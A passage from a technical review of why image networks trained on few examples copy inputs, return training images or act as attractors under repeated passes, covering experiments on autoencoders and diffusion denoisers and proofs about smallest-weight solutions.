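where I is the identity matrix, on random inputs whose targets were the same inputs with noise added. The average target is the input itself, so the identity map is the best possible answer. Setting both W₁ and W₂ to zero would achieve it, but the networks usually found another solution. If the noise was equally strong in every direction, the first layer approximately rotated or reflected the input and the second reversed this. Writing each W as a product of two matrices, which does not change what the network can represent, made the weights shrink to zero after all.

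This supports the view that how a network is built influences which of several equally good solutions training finds. But Arditi and colleagues trained their networks on fresh random inputs that varied in every direction, so the networks had no unfamiliar directions in which to over-generalise. Their result concerns how layers divide the work of copying, whereas training on a single image does not determine whether the network learns to copy at all.

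Shortcuts may also protect against over-generalisation less well in practice than in the single-image test, because residual networks usually have an input layer before the first block and an output layer after the last, both without shortcuts. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, calculated the smallest total of squared weights with which a linear network of this kind can represent a given function. Weight decay favours functions for which this total is small. The blocks can copy their input with all their weights at zero, but the input and output layers need non-zero weights for every dimension they transmit. When weights inside the blocks are penalised heavily, the identity map on a 784-pixel image needs a total 784 times as large as a map that keeps only the part of the input proportional to one training image.

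By this reasoning, a residual network trained on a single 7 with weight decay should tend to return a brighter or darker 7. Zhang and colleagues used neither weight decay nor separate input and output layers, so their result does not contradict the calculation. Boix-Adsera also notes that training may not find the solution with the smallest weights, and that the tendency may differ without weight decay.

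No published study appears to have repeated the single-image test with a transformer by late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024), which examines denoisers trained on between 10 and 100,000 images. Their attention maps, which record how strongly patches influence one another, looked much the same for different input images. The maps were also local, meaning that patches drew mainly on their neighbours, and the study identifies this locality as an inductive bias of the design. This attention pattern and the shortcuts around a transformer's blocks should both make copying easier, which would fit Shrivastava's failure to obtain training-like images from transformers. However, denoising differs too much from copying for this evidence to settle how a transformer would behave in the single-image test.

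## Experiments that feed a network its own output

Zhang and colleagues studied a single pass through each network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues fed each network's output back into it many times, using networks trained on up to 2,000 images, and found that this often turns random noise into a nearly exact copy of one training image.

### Fitting an image and recovering it

Training images cannot always be recovered from a network alone, even if it returns each of them unchanged. The identity map returns every image unchanged, so it fits any training set and contains no information about which images were in it. If the training images are attractors, recovery becomes possible because repeatedly feeding the network its own output can lead to them.

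Radhakrishnan and colleagues test whether a training image is an attractor by checking whether every eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian at that image is below 1 in absolute value. If even one has an absolute value above 1, the image is not an attractor. A 64 by 64 pixel colour photograph has 12,288 values, so the test involves 12,288 eigenvalues.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a fixed point of an arbitrary function in d dimensions would pass this test with a probability of about 1 in 2ᵈ, as if each eigenvalue had an even chance of passing. Attractors in neural networks are less surprising than this estimate implies, because the networks are not arbitrary functions. Fumero and colleagues fed random inputs to 12 standard image-recognition networks before training, and in all 12 the outputs varied less than the inputs. But a tendency to shrink differences does not guarantee attractors.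 Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, for many types of unit, infinitely many settings of the weights fit a single image without making it an attractor.

The eigenvalue test shows that inputs sufficiently close to the image will converge to it, but not how large the basin of attraction is. Eigenvalues also describe only long-run behaviour, so an input can move away from an attractor for a few passes before approaching it. To find out what happens to random noise, one has to run the network on it.

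### Five hundred photographs

In the main experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a ten-layer fully connected network, with 1,024 units per layer, on 500 photographs from ImageNet. They continued until the mean squared error was at most 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs passed the eigenvalue test.

They then applied the network repeatedly to 40,000 photographs it had not seen, 10,000 images of uniform random noise and 10,000 of normally distributed noise. They stopped each run when another pass moved the image by less than 10⁻⁸, and counted the result as a match if it was within 10⁻⁷ of a training photograph. They found no spurious attractors, so noise in this network ends up at a training image rather than at a blend or a new image of the same kind.

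The search could have missed attractors with small basins, because finding none in 10,000 runs suggests only that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of such noise images lead to one. It also could not detect fixed points that repel nearby inputs.

Squashed outputs cannot explain this result, because each unit computes cos x − x, which has no upper or lower limit. The narrow layers make the test easier to pass, because they force at least 11,264 of the 12,288 eigenvalues to be zero at every image, with or without training. The remaining 1,024 could still have been greater than 1.

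Two further experiments avoid this problem. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ten-layer networks with 2,048 units per layer on 2,000 MNIST digits and on 1,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. These layers are wider than the images, which have 784 and 1,024 pixels respectively. Every training image again became an attractor.

The CIFAR-10 network is similar in size to the one in Shrivastava's dog experiment and was trained on the same number of images. This makes it more likely that at least some of Shrivastava's dogs were copies of training images. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Shrivastava's network used different units, and the type of unit strongly affects how many images become attractors.

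### One pass and many passes

When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the MNIST network the 58,000 digits left out of its training set, the output of the first pass looked much like the input, although the average error, 0.0135, was more than a million times the training error. Repeatedly feeding the output back into the network turned these digits into training digits.

This network would therefore seem to copy its input in a single-pass test and to return training images in a repeated test. Both descriptions are correct, because small changes add up over many passes.

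*Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019), a preprint first posted in 2018, proves that for any training set, some two-layer network reproduces typical images to any desired accuracy and still has every training image as an attractor. The proof does not show that training would find such a network, but it does mean that good copies after one pass do not rule out memorisation. Some of the shallow convolutional networks that seemed to copy everything in Zhang and colleagues' experiments might have produced the 7 after enough passes.

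Other networks need only one pass. The preprint describes a 14-layer network, trained on 20 MNIST digits, that turned arbitrary images directly into one of those digits. A convolutional network trained on ten CIFAR-10 pictures did the same, but a seven-layer network trained on 100 digits needed repeated passes. Zhang and colleagues' deep networks, trained on two or three images, returned blends of those images after one pass, so a network with a small training set does not always output a single training image.

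### Depth, width and training method

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks of different depths and widths on 100 MNIST digits to measure the effect of network size. The table shows how many digits became attractors.

| Hidden layers | 128 units per layer | 256 units per layer | 512 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
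| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 26 | 83 | 86 | 94 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

Depth has a larger effect than width. With 512 units per layer, the number of stored digits rises from 0 to 99 as the network grows from 1 hidden layer to 31. Extra width usually helps, but at 31 layers the network with 256 units stored two fewer digits than the one with 128, so small differences may be due to chance. Narrow layers alone are not enough to create attractors, since the networks with one hidden layer stored no digits even though that layer was narrower than a digit's 784 pixels.

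As the networks became deeper, the largest eigenvalue at each training image tended towards zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that adding layers may work much like adding passes. These results support Shrivastava's claim that over-generalisation increases with depth, but a count of attractors does not show how far their basins extend. The preprint provides some evidence on this from networks trained on 1,000 digits. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started from other images and measured the proportion of training digits that the networks reached, which increased with both depth and width.

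The training method matters as much as size. In another set of experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with 11 hidden layers of 256 units on 100 greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. With ReLU units, plain gradient descent made 28 of the pictures attractors, Adam 38 and RMSprop 97. With cos x − x units, plain gradient descent made 5 of them attractors and Adam all 100. The main experiment with 500 photographs also used cos x − x units and Adam, so it tested one of the most favourable combinations.

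The range of the starting weights had a large effect, but its direction depended on the type of unit. Networks trained with Adam and SELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU, stored 78 pictures when the starting weights lay between −0.01 and 0.01, but only 13 when they lay between −0.15 and 0.15. With cos x − x units, the same change raised the number from 26 to 100. The size of the pixel values may also matter. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, calculated that in extremely wide sigmoid networks trained on several examples, the largest eigenvalue drops below 1 as the examples' values become larger overall.

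Radhakrishnan and colleagues found attractors in every setting in which training reached a low enough error, though in one of those settings only 2 of the 100 pictures were attractors. There were no spurious attractors in the main experiment, but some of the networks with SELU units had them.

Convolutional networks can store images too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained one U-Net on 10 CIFAR-10 pictures and another on 100 small ImageNet photographs. In both cases, repeatedly feeding the network its own output led to training images. They observed that storing images this way generally requires units that receive information from the whole image. Shrivastava's U-Nets settled on images that did not resemble the training data. Larger training sets or a higher training error might explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the two set-ups directly.

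### A film recovered from noise

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained a network to turn each image in a sequence into the next. They used 389 frames from the Disney film *Steamboat Willie*, with the last frame leading back to the first. When they started from random noise and applied the network repeatedly, it produced all the training frames in order, one per pass. Such a repeating sequence is called a limit cycle, and it attracts nearby inputs as a single attractor does.

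Sequences are easier to store than separate images. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units stored 100 MNIST digits as a single loop, whereas an autoencoder of the same size stored none of them as attractors. This is because the eigenvalue test for a loop applies to all the passes combined, so some passes can push nearby inputs apart if the others pull them together by more. An autoencoder has to meet the test at every image separately.

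Small reductions compound over a long loop. If each pass through the film reduced a deviation by an average of 2 per cent, one full cycle of 389 passes would reduce it to about 0.04 per cent of its original size.

### Recovering damaged training images

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also started from damaged copies of the 500 training photographs, with parts covered by noise or coloured squares, and applied the network repeatedly. It often restored the original photograph, and even with half the image damaged it did so far more often than expected by chance. In the failures they show, the network settled on a different training photograph that looked similar.

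Choosing the training photograph closest to the damaged one, pixel by pixel, gave similar recovery rates. Each photograph's basin may therefore consist roughly of the images closer to that photograph than to any other in the training set. If this also holds far from the training images, most random noise should end up at the few photographs closest to a plain, even tone, because other differences between the photographs barely affect their distance from the noise. This calls for some caution, because in two dimensions, with six training points, the basins had clearly different shapes from the regions closest to each point.

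Later work found that repeatedly feeding a network its own output often fails to recover training images. Abitbul and Dar (2023), in *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?*, erased many pixels from training images and compared this simple repetition with their own method, which alternates between applying the network and estimating which pixels are missing, so that the surviving pixels continue to guide the search. In one test on a U-Net trained on 50 photographs of house numbers, their method recovered 78 per cent of the images almost exactly, while repetition recovered 4 per cent.

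Abitbul and Dar also trained a 20-layer fully connected network on 25,000 photographs, stopping at an error of 10⁻⁴. By a looser standard of success, repeatedly feeding the network its own output recovered between 1 and 8 per cent of the images, depending on which pixels were missing, and their method recovered between 45 and 57 per cent. To check that the method was not simply filling in missing pixels, they tried it on images from outside the training sets of their most closely fitted networks. It did not produce a near-exact copy of any of them.

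These networks therefore hold more information about their training images than repetition reveals. The low figures for repetition are still the relevant ones for over-generalisation, because the other method keeps correcting the output to match the surviving pixels. These figures do not show that the outputs were unlike the training data, since a run that ended at the wrong training image would also count as a failure.

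Every method that Abitbul and Dar tested failed to recover training images when the training error was high enough. Exact recovery needs an almost perfect fit, but a network can have attractors before it fits its training images well. In the preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that one convolutional network had attractors throughout training, even when they stopped it early. Those attractors were the network's current versions of the training images, which do not have to match the originals closely.

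### From single images to general features

Most of these training sets are tiny by current standards. Fumero and colleagues tested whether attractors change as the training set grows. They trained convolutional autoencoders with 128 numbers in the middle layer on samples of different sizes from collections of digits, clothing and CIFAR photographs. The larger the sample, the less the attractors resembled individual training images. The researchers again measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which can also be high for a blurred average, so the result does not show what the attractors became.

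*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) directly examines the weights of a two-layer denoiser. It reports that the weights contained the faces themselves after training on five faces, but reflected general statistics of the data after training on 10,000.

Noise may not lead to anything recognisable in a network trained on a very large collection of images. Fumero and colleagues studied the autoencoder that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to compress and restore pictures. They started from 4,096 samples of noise in its middle layer and applied the network repeatedly. The attractors they displayed looked like textures and geometric patterns. Weighted sums of a few of these attractors approximated photographs, satellite images and medical slides more accurately than sums of the same number of random patterns. The attractors therefore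 reflect something about images in general, but this is not over-generalisation in Shrivastava's sense because they do not look like the training images.

An attractor can also represent an extreme case of the data. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on states of the Ising model, a grid of magnets that each point up or down. Repeated passes through the network moved most states a long way, with a late drift towards stronger magnetisation. The most strongly magnetised states hardly moved, which suggests a stable fixed point there.

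The clearest evidence on individual images in a large training set comes from a diffusion model, whose denoiser takes the noise level as a setting. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) fixed that setting and fed the denoiser's output back in. They first worked out what would happen with a mathematically perfect denoiser for a finite training set. For this denoiser, every training image is an attractor at a low noise level. At higher levels, the attractors of similar images merge until only one remains, close to the average of the whole set.

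López Amado and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with 64 of them repeated between 2 and 800 times. They measured the highest noise level at which a photograph stayed roughly the same over 50 passes through the network. The median was 0.142 for photographs that appeared once and 0.137 for photographs outside the training set, so appearing once in the training set made almost no difference. For photographs repeated at least 8 times, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.43.

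Increasing the number of passes to 500 left the limit for photographs repeated 800 times unchanged, but lowered the limit for those seen once by a factor of more than 100. The repeated photographs were therefore fixed points, while the others were only drifting away slowly. A second network, trained without the repetitions, did not retain the same 64 photographs in this way, so the cause was the repetition and not something about the pictures.

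When López Amado and colleagues added coloured digits to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the network retained many of the digits, even ones that appeared only once, noticeably better than similar digits it had not seen. An unusual image can be retained without repetition because it has no close neighbours whose attractors could absorb its own. These experiments started from the images themselves, so they show which images the network retains, but not how often random noise would lead to them.

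*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a search for memorised images that does not need a candidate image. The search repeatedly adds noise to an image and removes the noise, but never adds enough to erase the image completely. Moderate amounts of noise led to simple memorised pictures, such as logos and web page templates, and larger amounts led to more detailed ones.

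## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

Researchers have proved why some simple networks, given noise, output different noise, the same noise or a training image. These networks have one or two layers, or are infinitely wide or deep. Each proof also makes assumptions about the starting weights, the size of the trained weights or the arrangement of the training images.

### One layer and one training image

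The easiest network to analyse is a single fully connected layer, f(x) = Wx. Zhang and colleagues derive exactly what it learns from one image x̂, such as their 7. Half the squared error has the gradient

(W − I) x̂ x̂ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of the training image, so gradient descent can only add multiples of the training image to the rows of W. At any point in training, the weights therefore have the form

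W = W⁰ + u x̂ᵀ

where W⁰ holds the random starting weights and u is a list of numbers, one per pixel. A perfect fit requires Wx̂ = x̂, and only one u achieves this:

u = (x̂ − W⁰x̂) / ‖x̂‖²

Substituting it gives the output for any input x:

f(x) = c x̂ + W⁰(x − c x̂), with c = x̂ᵀx / ‖x̂‖²

The first term is the part of the input that lies along the training image. The second is the rest of the input, where training has not corrected the starting weights.

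Random pixels lie almost entirely in the second part. If their values are centred on zero, their correlation with any one 784-pixel image is typically about 1/√784, or 0.036. Starting weights of a common size roughly preserve the length of an input, so the output is noise containing a 7 at less than 4 per cent of the noise's strength. The starting weights would have to be about 28 times smaller for the 7 to be as strong as the noise. If they start at zero, the output is only a faint 7, with its light and dark reversed for half of all noise images.

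Pixel scaling also matters. Zhang and colleagues shifted their pixel values so that the average over MNIST was zero. If pixels run from 0 to 1 instead, neither a digit nor uniform noise has negative values, and their cosine similarity is about 0.34. A one-layer network starting from zero weights would then turn such noise into a 7 at roughly 58 per cent of its normal brightness.

With several training images, the first term becomes the projection of the input onto their span, the set of all weighted sums of those images. The output is then a blend of training images, possibly with negative coefficients, plus noise from the network's starting weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note in their preprint that this noise disappears if the weights start at zero. A hundred independent images span 100 of the 784 dimensions, so an input of zero-centred noise would keep about 36 per cent of its length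 when projected. With 784 independent images, the network would copy any input, but MNIST doesn't contain that many because some edge pixels are black in every digit. Feeding the output back in has no effect here, since projecting the blend again leaves it unchanged.

The preprint extends this result to a layer that ends in a squashing function such as a sigmoid. The output is then what you get by undoing the squashing on each training image, blending the results and squashing the blend. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that there are fewer images than pixels and that training uses a special schedule of step sizes. For a sigmoid, each pixel must also be either darker than mid-grey in every training image or brighter than mid-grey in every one, which can be arranged by rescaling the brightness.

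### Why one image can teach a convolutional layer to copy

A convolutional layer with one 5-by-5 filter has only 25 weights, and a 28-by-28 image provides 784 patches to learn them from. The correct output for each patch is its middle pixel. If 25 of the patches are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, only one filter fits them all, and it copies every image perfectly. A fully connected layer has 614,656 weights to learn from the same 784 pixels.

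When there are fewer independent patches, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the copying error that grows with the number of missing patches. This limit therefore depends on the content of the training image. A plain picture has few independent patches, and adding a black border doesn't help.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a linear convolutional network needs a minimum number of layers to memorise a single image. To memorise it, the network must project every input onto that image, so each output pixel must depend on every input pixel. If the filters reach one pixel in each direction, information needs 27 layers to cross an image 28 pixels wide. With 5-by-5 filters, which reach two pixels, it needs 14. Adding more filters per layer doesn't lower the minimum. The proof does not show that networks above the minimum will memorise, and it does not cover networks with constant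 offsets, which can produce a fixed image without using the input.

### The slope at a single training image

None of these results explains attractors, because a projection leaves every blend where it is. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a training image can become an attractor in a network with one hidden layer,

f(z) = W₁ φ(W₂z)

where φ is the function that each hidden unit applies, such as a sigmoid. They train it on one image x of length 1.

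The proof assumes very special starting weights. Each hidden unit's incoming weights start as a multiple of the training image, and so do its outgoing weights, with the same multiples for every unit. Gradient descent preserves this pattern, so two numbers, u and v, describe the whole network. With k hidden units,

f(z) = k u φ(v xᵀz) x

Every output is therefore a multiple of the training image. A perfect fit requires k u φ(v) = 1. If the input is a times the training image, the output is k u φ(va) times the training image, and the slope of this at a = 1 is k u v φ′(v). Dividing by k u φ(v), which equals 1, gives

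λ = v φ′(v) / φ(v)

The top eigenvalue is λ, and the others are all zero because the network's output depends only on the component of the input along the training image. The image is an attractor if λ is between −1 and 1.

The value of v depends on where training starts. In an example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues with two sigmoid units, u and v both start at 1. Training with very small steps ends at u ≈ 0.697 and v ≈ 0.929, which gives λ ≈ 0.263. When they trained such a network, the result agreed to three decimal places.

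In this example, every input ends up at the training image. Noise at right angles to the image gives φ(0) = 0.5 in each hidden unit, so the first output is the training image at 70 per cent of its brightness. Further passes through the network raise the brightness to 92, 98 and 99 per cent. But much of this follows from the starting weights, which restrict the network to multiples of the training image even before training. The theorem determines the slope along the image, but not the behaviour in the other 783 directions when the starting weights are random.

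Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a network can fit an image perfectly without making it an attractor. Their proof covers any smooth φ for which the expression for λ exceeds 1 in absolute value over some range. In the two-unit example, v = −2 and u ≈ 4.19 also fit the image perfectly, but λ is then about −1.76, so each pass overshoots the image and moves nearby inputs further from it.

The proof for one image extends to deeper networks, and the slope gets smaller as depth and width increase. For several images, with similar starting weights, the outputs are still provably blends of the training images, but there is no general formula for the eigenvalues.

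The preprint has a theorem for several images and a very wide layer of ReLU units. The theorem assumes that the first layer's weights are fixed, the second layer's weights start at zero, and no two training images have overlapping hidden values. The last assumption is hard to satisfy, because in such a wide layer the hidden values for any two images overlap to some extent.

### Very wide networks and several images

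Jiang and Pehlevan do without the special starting weights, but their networks have infinitely wide layers of sigmoid units. In this limit, each weight barely moves during training, and a fixed function Θ determines the result. Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ also changes the output for x. After training on a single image x₁,

f(x) = f₀(x) + [Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁)] (x₁ − f₀(x₁))

where f₀ is the untrained network. Each input receives the correction that the network learned for x₁, multiplied by a ratio that depends on how similar the input is to x₁.

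As layers are added, Θ approaches the same value for every pair of inputs, so the ratio approaches 1. The untrained network also becomes flatter, because a sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter. In a very deep network, f₀(x) and f₀(x₁) therefore nearly cancel, and the output is close to x₁ whatever the input. Jiang and Pehlevan suggest that this explains why Zhang and colleagues' deep fully connected networks gave constant outputs. It can only be part of the explanation, because those networks had ReLU units rather than sigmoids, and deep linear networks were also biased towards the 7.

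The argument fails with two or more images, because a network that responds identically to every input cannot fit different targets. For this case, Jiang and Pehlevan analyse one hidden layer and training images that all have the same length r. If r is small, the hidden units stay in the nearly straight middle part of the sigmoid, and the network is approximately a linear map plus a constant. If such a network reproduces n images, it also reproduces every blend of them whose weights add up to 1. This produces n − 1 eigenvalues of 1, so the training images can fail to be attractors. In simulations with ten-dimensional inputs, training on 2, 5 and 8 points gave 10, 40 and 70 per cent of eigenvalues near 1, as predicted.

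If r is large, the hidden units saturate, and learning one image hardly affects the outputs for the others. The largest eigenvalue then drops to about ½ or less, and every training image becomes an attractor. This calculation assumes that no training image is a multiple of another.

One condition of the small-r result is that r is less than twice the square root of the number of pixels, which is 56 for MNIST. Digits with pixels from 0 to 1 have a length of about 9, so the theory predicts that a very wide network with one hidden layer will not reliably turn them into attractors. Networks of ordinary width may behave differently because their weights change more during training, which can saturate the units and bring the eigenvalues close to zero.

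### Why depth favours functions that use few dimensions

A separate line of theory asks which function a network can represent with the smallest weights. Weight decay favours such functions. For a linear map f(x) = Ax, the smallest possible total of squared weights in a fully connected network with L layers is

L (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the factors by which A stretches its main directions. Suppose one map stretches a single direction by 4 and deletes the rest, while another keeps four directions at their original length. In a two-layer network, both have a total of 8. In a ten-layer network, the first has a total of about 13 and the second 40. As depth increases, the size of the stretch matters less, and the total per layer approaches the number of directions used.

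*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* extends this to ReLU networks. The first layers can compress the input to k numbers, the many middle layers only have to pass these numbers on, and the last layers can build the output from them. Each middle layer adds k to the total, so in a very deep network, reducing k lowers the total more than simplifying the first and last layers would.

A network can reduce each image in any finite training set to one number and still reproduce it. It can give each image its own position on a line, then map the line to a curve that passes through the images in that order. The best solution for a very deep network with weight decay is approximately of this kind. Such a network would also reduce random noise to one number, so its output would lie close to the curve, either at a training image or between two of them.

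This solution needs larger weights as the training set grows, because the length of a curve through N images scattered over a k-dimensional manifold grows as N^(1 − 1/k), and a longer curve needs steeper slopes. With enough data and a moderate depth, the smallest-weight network should therefore use as many dimensions as the data have. Such an autoencoder projects nearby inputs onto the data manifold, so its output can be a new image of the same kind. The proof does not apply to random pixels, which are too far from the manifold.

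However, in the same paper's experiments, gradient descent never reached a solution with too few dimensions, even in very deep networks. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) proves that depth alone pushes a simplified model of deep classifiers towards solutions with few dimensions. It also suggests that skip connections, the shortcuts in residual networks, may counteract this effect, because most of the networks in earlier experiments had skip connections and those experiments did not find such solutions.

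### The exact denoiser

Denoising leaves less open than reconstruction does. Gaussian noise can turn a clean image into any array of pixel values, however improbable, so the average error depends on the output for every possible input. For a finite training set, a single function minimises this average, the exact denoiser:

D(y) = Σₙ wₙxₙ, with wₙ proportional to exp(−‖y − xₙ‖² / 2σ²)

Here y is the noisy input, the xₙ are the training images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the weights wₙ add up to 1. Each wₙ is the probability that y came from xₙ. The output is always a blend of training images, but the blend may be very uneven. With σ = 0.1, an image whose squared distance from the input is smaller by 0.1 gets about 150 times as much weight. Changing one pixel from black to white can alter the squared distance by as much as 1.

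Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023) point out in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* that as the noise level σ approaches zero, the exact denoiser returns the training image nearest to the input. When σ is very large, it weights all the training images equally and returns their average. The same random pixels can therefore produce a training image or a grey average, depending on σ.

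A diffusion model that learned this function perfectly at every noise level could only reproduce its training set. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this a failure of the generative model and concludes that training needs some form of regularisation, a constraint that stops the network from learning the exact solution. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the last stage of sampling with the exact denoiser as essentially a search for the nearest training image.

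The last steps appear to matter most. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics with Respect to Data Geometries and Denoisers* (2024) reports that when heavy noise corrupted the outputs of the exact CIFAR-10 denoiser during the intermediate steps, the process still ended at a training image. The paper's theorem requires only that the denoiser approach the exact one as the noise level goes to zero.

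The exact denoiser is hard to learn at low noise because it becomes very steep. Halfway between two clean points a distance d apart, its slope is d²/(4σ²), so halving the noise level σ makes it four times as steep. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves that the exact solution becomes irregular in this way and argues that large learning rates prevent a network from memorising.

### The smallest-weight denoiser on a line

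Zeno and colleagues show what a network might learn instead, using one hidden layer of ReLU units and a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the input directly to the output. The training set contains a limited number of noisy copies of each clean point, and the copies of different points do not overlap. Many functions fit such a set perfectly. The researchers look for the one that needs the smallest weights, not counting the skip connection and the constant offsets. A very slight penalty on the remaining weights favours this function.

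When the inputs are single numbers, the size of the weights is equivalent to the total change in the function's slope. The function must be flat across the noisy copies of each clean point, because they all have the same target. Between two flat stretches it has to climb, and a straight line does this with the least change in slope. Beyond the outermost copies the function stays flat, which adds no change in slope. Zeno and colleagues prove that this function is the only solution.

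Take clean points at 0.2 and 0.8, with noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. The smallest-weight network needs two hidden units:

f(y) = 0.2 + 1.5 max(0, y − 0.3) − 1.5 max(0, y − 0.7)

The network returns 0.2 for every input below 0.3 and 0.8 for every input above 0.7, and its output rises with a slope of 1.5 in between. The table compares it with the exact denoiser for Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and with the same kind of network trained without noise.

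| Input | Trained without noise | Smallest-weight denoiser | Exact denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.228 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.799 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The smallest-weight denoiser turns an input of 5, which is far outside the training data, into a training value in one pass. It changes inputs between the clean points much less per pass. Starting from 0.45, repeated passes give 0.425, 0.3875, 0.331, 0.247 and then 0.2, because each pass on the slope multiplies the distance from 0.5 by 1.5. The exact denoiser moves 0.45 most of the way to 0.2 in a single pass.

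Zeno and colleagues prove that every input except the border points, such as 0.5 here, moves closer to a clean point. Their formal definition requires a single shrinking factor below 1 for all these inputs. The example has no such factor because inputs very close to 0.5 hardly move. They still reach a clean point eventually.

The smallest-weight network has a lower error on new data than the exact denoiser if new clean points can appear anywhere between the training points and the noise is low enough. The exact denoiser moves a new point to the nearest training point, while the network leaves it roughly where it is.

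More noisy copies would eventually bring the network closer to the exact denoiser, but the number needed grows exponentially. With 9,000 copies per clean point, the noise seen in training reaches only about three standard deviations on each side of the point. Zeno and colleagues trained networks on four clean points, some with 9,000 fixed copies of each and others with fresh noise at every step. The two methods gave indistinguishable functions, with the predicted flat and sloping parts.

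### What training noise and skip connections change

Without noise, the training set in the example contains only the two clean points, and each is its own target. The skip connection can copy the input by itself, with the hidden units' weights at zero. No other fit has smaller weights, so the network learns the identity map and returns 5 for an input of 5.

Even training noise of at most 0.01 changes this solution. The network still returns 0.8 for an input of 5, but the slope between the clean points falls to about 1.03, so one pass nearly copies its input there. Repeated passes still lead from 0.45 to 0.2, but it takes 53 passes instead of 5.

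Training with noise also guarantees attractors if the denoiser learns to map every input in a small region around a clean image to that image. The denoiser is then constant in that region, so all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian at the image are zero, which makes the image an attractor.

The skip connection matters because it makes copying free. Without it, hidden units would have to do the copying. To reproduce 0.2 and 0.8, a single unit is enough:

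f(y) = 0.2 + max(0, y − 0.2)

The identity map needs at least two units, one for large inputs and one for small ones, and its penalty is twice that of the one-unit network. The one-unit network copies an input of 5 but turns −5 into 0.2. Its mirror image, which has the same penalty, copies −5 and turns 5 into 0.8. So even without training noise, a weight penalty can lead a network with no skip connection to over-generalise on one side of the data.

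These results hold when the weight penalty excludes the skip connection and training finds the smallest weights. Zhang and colleagues' residual networks also tended to copy their input, but they were trained without a weight penalty, so this proof does not explain why.

### From numbers to images

For images, Zeno and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a stronger condition, that the network must return the clean image for every input inside a ball around that image. They also assume that the balls don't overlap, which is realistic for some standard tests. In BSD68, a collection of photographs used to test denoisers, the two closest photographs are about 97 apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a photograph by about 40.

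Zeno and colleagues prove that if the training images lie in a linear subspace, the smallest-weight denoiser first discards the part of its input outside that subspace, then produces an output inside it. Training images always lie in their own span, so the denoiser always turns random pixels into a weighted sum of the training images. If the images all lie on one line, the denoiser applies the flat-and-sloping function along that line.

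More complicated arrangements allow exact solutions only in special cases. In one, the images lie on several rays that start from a common image and form obtuse angles with each other. The network then applies a separate flat-and-sloping function along each ray and adds the results. When the images form a shape with only acute angles, Zeno and colleagues conjecture a solution and prove it for an equilateral triangle. They have no conjecture for shapes that mix the two kinds of angle more freely.

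The ball condition also assumes more than ordinary training provides, because a few hundred noisy copies of a 784-pixel image cannot fill a 784-dimensional ball. Zeno and colleagues suggest that a flat disc with fewer dimensions would be a more accurate model.

### Where repeated denoising ends

Zeno, Manor and colleagues (2025), in *When Diffusion Models Memorize*, use these solutions to work out where repeated denoising leads. They take one training image as a corner, which can be the zero image (0 at every pixel), and assume that the directions from it to the other images are all at right angles to each other. The smallest-weight denoiser then treats each direction separately, as in the example on a line.

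The first process analysed has a fixed noise level and moves the image continuously towards the denoiser's output. Along the direction from the corner to each training image, the image moves to whichever of the two is nearer. The possible end points are therefore the corner, the other training images and every sum of them, which are the corners of a box. With 30 images besides the zero image, there are about a billion end points, and only 31 of them are training images. The rest are spurious attractors. In pixels, a sum of two digits would look like one digit printed over the other.

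The strength of the starting noise determines which of these end points are likely. A digit with pixels from 0 to 1 has a length of about 9.4, so noise must extend at least 4.7 in the digit's direction to end up on the digit's side. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel almost never extends that far, and if digits met the right-angle condition, nearly all such noise would end at the zero image. Zeno and colleagues started their simulations from noise much larger than the training points.

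A diffusion model lowers the noise level as it goes, which can stop the process before the image reaches a corner of the box. The denoiser quickly pulls the image onto the surface of the box, then moves it slowly along the surface towards a corner. This movement weakens as the noise level falls. Under a low-noise approximation, the process ends either at a corner, which may be a training image or a sum, or at some other point on the surface. Zeno and colleagues regard the surface as the network's own version of a data manifold, and the sums and other surface points as a form of generalisation.

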